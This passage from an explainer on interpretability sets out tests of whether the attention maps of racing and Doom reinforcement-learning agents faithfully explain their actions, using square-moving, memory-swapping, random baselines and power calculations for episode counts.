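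It remains unknown how often a change in the image affects the racing agent's controller by altering which positions are selected. One could test this by recording frames from ordinary races, repainting the grass in each, and counting how often the ten selected positions and the steering change.

### Moving the squares

To test relevance, researchers can change the positions that reach the controller without changing the picture. They can't delete a position, because the controller always takes twenty numbers, and replacing the pair with zeros would indicate the top left corner. They could shift a square's position by one step of four pixels, or replace it with the position of the square that had the same rank at another moment.

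*Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) reports an early test of this kind on a network that predicts steering from road video. Kim and Canny grouped the areas of high attention into blobs, blacked out each blob in turn, and measured how much worse the prediction became. On two sets of driving videos, 62% and 58% of the blobs were spurious, meaning that blacking them out had little effect on the prediction.

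Their explanation is that attention has to pass along anything that might matter, such as bushes where road signs often stand, and the rest of the network then determines what does. Some of the racing agent's ten positions might likewise have no effect on its controller's output.

If the controller uses the squares to locate the road edge, moving a square across the edge should change the steering more than moving it the same distance along the edge. The move across takes the square off the edge, whereas a square moved along the edge still marks it. Because both moves are the same size, a controller that reacts to any unfamiliar number would not pass this test.

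Moving squares one at a time can hide the influence of neighbours that carry the same information, so researchers should also move them in groups. Ten squares form $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ groups, counting the empty one. Because the controller is so small, testing every group takes about 2.5 million multiplications per frame, roughly one and a half times the computation of a single attention step.

Painting over a patch of the image is a worse test, because the agent may well attend to another patch on the same edge instead. Kim and Bansal found that their driving network similarly shifted its attention to other cues after they removed parts of the scene.

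The closest published test on the racing agent, the false lane, moved all the squares together, so it can't show whether each one matters.

### Swapping the memory

If a single map explained the action completely, the controller would do the same thing with any memory. The simplest test is to reset the memory mid-race. But the controller normally has a blank memory only at the start, when the car is standing still, so it might react badly just because the situation is unfamiliar. A fairer test is to swap in the memory from a moment in another race when the car was moving at a similar speed.

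The reverse test holds the memory fixed and changes the picture. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) ran this test on an agent with soft attention and a memory. They let it play more than 200 undisturbed frames, then repeatedly fed it the last frame, blurred in a different place each time. The places where blurring changed the agent's policy corresponded well with its attention map. This is good evidence that this agent's map is faithful, though the comparison was made by eye.

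### Changing the game instead of the picture

Most of these tests alter what the agent receives. Atrey and colleagues prefer to alter the state of the game and let the game draw the new picture, so that everything in it fits together. They distinguish three kinds of intervention:

- A distortion changes the pixels but not the state of the game, as when someone adds faint noise to the picture.
- A semantics-preserving intervention changes the state of the game but keeps the thing of interest intact. A mirrored track, for example, still has road edges.
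- A "fat-hand" intervention changes more than the researcher intended. Moving the car to a new place changes the edges, the corner markings and the grass all at once.

Two changes to the racing game would distinguish the road-edge claim from rival explanations. With the corner markings removed, an agent that steers by the edges should still take the corners. Widening the road moves the edges but not the centre line. The squares lie mostly on the left, so the car may be keeping a learned distance from the left edge. If so, it should drive further left on the wider road. If it balances its distances from both edges, it should stay in the middle.

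Widening the road also has slight side effects, because it shrinks the grass and gives the car more room for error. Even a car that steers worse might stay on a wider road, so the score is a poor measure of steering. The car's position on the road is a better one.

The problem is clearer in *Doom*. Removing the fireballs from the game will make the agent live longer even if it never paid them any attention, because nothing can hit it. A better test is to remove some fireballs from the picture the agent sees but leave them in the game. The agent often sees frames with few fireballs, so the edited picture will look normal. If the agent uses the fireballs' positions to dodge, it should die sooner. If it mostly moves back and forth, as Pinto and Tavares suspect, it should survive about as long as before.

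Tang and colleagues' changes to the walls and floor come closest to a published test of this kind, but they left the fireballs alone.

### Comparing with random squares

A controller may react badly to any change in its input, so the effect of changing the selected squares needs to be compared with the effect of changing other squares. A good template is the test by Zheng and colleagues, who hid words from a model's reasoning and compared the effect with that of hiding equal numbers of low-ranked, random and similarly placed words.

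One can also train a second agent on random selections. In *Learning to Perceive in Deep Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Querido, Sardinha and Melo (2023) built an agent that receives only a "glimpse" of the screen, sharp in the middle and coarser further out. They compared it with an agent that learned to play from glimpses at random places. The table gives average scores over three training runs, with standard deviations.

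| Game | Learned glimpses | Random glimpses |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19.8 ± 0.9 | −20.2 ± 0.1 |
| Space Invaders | 544 ± 167 | 467 ± 51 |
| CarRacing | 641 ± 57 | 590 ± 13 |

Choosing where to look was essential in Pong, but the differences in the other two games were small enough to be due to chance. In CarRacing, each glimpse covered 80 by 80 pixels of a 96 by 96 picture, so even a random glimpse usually contained plenty of road. A map of this agent's glimpses would therefore be weak evidence about what it needs to drive.

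Average scores can also hide a real difference. In *Hard Attention Control By Mutual Information Maximization* (2021), random glimpses came closest of the baselines to the proposed method, but they failed to track moving objects.

Random selection removes more information in Tang and colleagues' design, because ten random positions contain no information about the scene, while a random glimpse still contains pixels. Giving the trained racing agent random positions would almost certainly ruin its driving, because its controller developed together with its attention step. That result would show that the controller uses the positions, but not that it uses them to find the road edge.

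An agent trained from the start on random positions would have to play blind, which would make it a useful baseline in *Doom*. If it survived nearly as long as the original agent, the squares on the fireballs would explain little of the original's success.

A related test reverses the map. *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) made an agent with soft attention give the most weight to the areas it normally gave the least. Its score in Breakout fell to the level of random play, but in Space Invaders, Seaquest and two other games it stayed higher. The paper concludes that the map marks useful areas. But the agent still beat random play in four games, which suggests that the low-weight areas were useful too.

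### Pictures the agent has never met

Blacking out part of a picture removes information, but it also creates an image unlike those in the network's training data. Jethani and colleagues point out that the network's outputs for such images may mean little. Retraining the network on masked images solves that problem, but the new network can learn to predict the answer from the shape of the mask.

A black square on the road edge would be a particularly bad choice for the racing agent, because the square's own sharp edges might attract or repel votes. Replacement positions should come from real races, since artificial lists of positions can be as unlike the controller's usual input as artificial pictures are unlike the attention step's.

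*VLA-Trace* uses two precautions that would work here. When it covers part of a robot's view, it tries background, black and mosaic fillings. If the robot fails with only one of them, the filling may be the cause. It also applies the same kind of intervention to something that shouldn't matter much. Blocking the robot model π0.5's access to the instruction while it produced actions lowered its success rate by 1.3 percentage points, whereas blocking its access to the image lowered it by 95.9, so the intervention alone was evidently not enough to make the model fail.

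Even so, according to the study, these failures should not be treated as equivalent to those a robot would have in an unfamiliar room. The study's interventions test whether a source of information is necessary, and what would be sufficient remains a question for later work.

### Same action, lower score

Zhang and colleagues designed their Interventional Significance Score to isolate the current decision, so a changed action never moves the robot into a different scene. This makes the cause of a change clear, but the score can miss harm that appears later.

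This could happen in the bottlenecked agents in several ways. A change might leave the current action the same but alter the controller's memory, so that the agent acts differently a second later. The *Doom* agent has only three moves, so the controller's output can also shift without changing the move. And recorded frames from good races don't include the awkward positions an agent might get into after a few small errors.

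The best test measures both the agent's action on matched frames and its score over whole episodes. The racing agent's response on matched frames can be measured exactly, but its scores vary between episodes, so comparing scores takes many episodes.

### How many episodes?

Suppose the scores have standard deviation $\sigma_1$ without the change and $\sigma_2$ with it, and the researcher wants to detect a drop of $\delta$ points. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of that size (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. The number of episodes needed in each condition is roughly

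$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{7.85\,(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Tang and colleagues report a deviation of 15 for the racing agent and 589 for the *Doom* agent on the unaltered games. If the change doesn't affect the deviation, a 10-point drop in racing takes about 35 episodes per condition:

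$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,(15^2 + 15^2)}{10^2} \approx 35$$

A 100-point drop in *Doom* takes about 545.

The racing figure is optimistic, because scores usually vary more after a change:

| Test | Drop to detect | Deviations before and after | Episodes per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, same deviation | 10 | 15 and 15 | 35 |
| Racing, as with the black bars | 10 | 15 and 35 | 114 |
| Racing, as with the red blob | 10 | 15 and 53 | 238 |
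| Racing, as with the altered colours | 10 | 15 and 112 | 1,002 |
| *Doom*, same deviation | 100 | 589 and 589 | 545 |

Even a deviation of 15 may be too low. Sinha and colleagues' 2 million unaltered races had a deviation of 49, which would raise the first figure from 35 to 377.

Tang and colleagues ran 100 episodes per condition. With that many episodes in *Doom*, a drop in score must be at least about 233 points, a fifth of the agent's score, to have an 80% chance of being detected. Pinto and Tavares ran 400, which lowers the required drop to about 117 points.

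Running both conditions on the same tracks can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. If the two conditions' scores have a correlation of 0.5 across tracks, about 18 tracks, each driven twice, are enough to detect the 10-point drop in the first row. Reusing the same starting conditions probably helps less in *Doom*, where two runs may soon have little in common once the agent makes a different move.

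Testing each of the ten squares separately requires more episodes. If none of them matters, ten tests at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm, assuming the tests are independent. Using a 0.5% level for each test lowers that chance to about 5%, but raises the 35 episodes to 60 and the 545 to 924.

To conclude that the change had no effect, one needs a confidence interval that excludes every drop large enough to matter. A drop that isn't statistically significant is not sufficient evidence.

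### What each result would allow one to say

The statements in this table apply to the trained agent in question and to scenes like the ones in the test.

| Pattern of results | Strongest statement it permits |
|---|---|
| Changing unselected regions changes the action even with the selection frozen | The map is incomplete, because information reaches the action around the selection |
| The action changes only when the selection is free | Unselected regions influence the action, but only through what gets selected |
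| The action stays the same in both cases | None of the changes tried outside the map influenced the current action |
| Moving one square changes the action | The controller uses that square's position on these frames |
| Moving single squares does nothing, but moving a group changes the action | The controller uses the group, and its members can stand in for each other |
| No group of squares changes the action, even with realistic replacements | The map shows what the agent selected, but not what determined this action |
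| The same squares lead to different actions with a different memory | The map for one frame leaves out part of the cause |
| The steering follows the edges when they move, but also changes with the markings or the grass | The agent uses the road edge together with other cues |
| The steering follows the edges when they move, and realistic changes to the markings, the grass and the rest of the scene don't affect it | The agent steers by the road edge |
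| Actions on matched frames stay the same, but scores fall | The change has an influence that the matched frames didn't capture |
| Scores show no significant drop | Any drop is probably no larger than the confidence interval allows |
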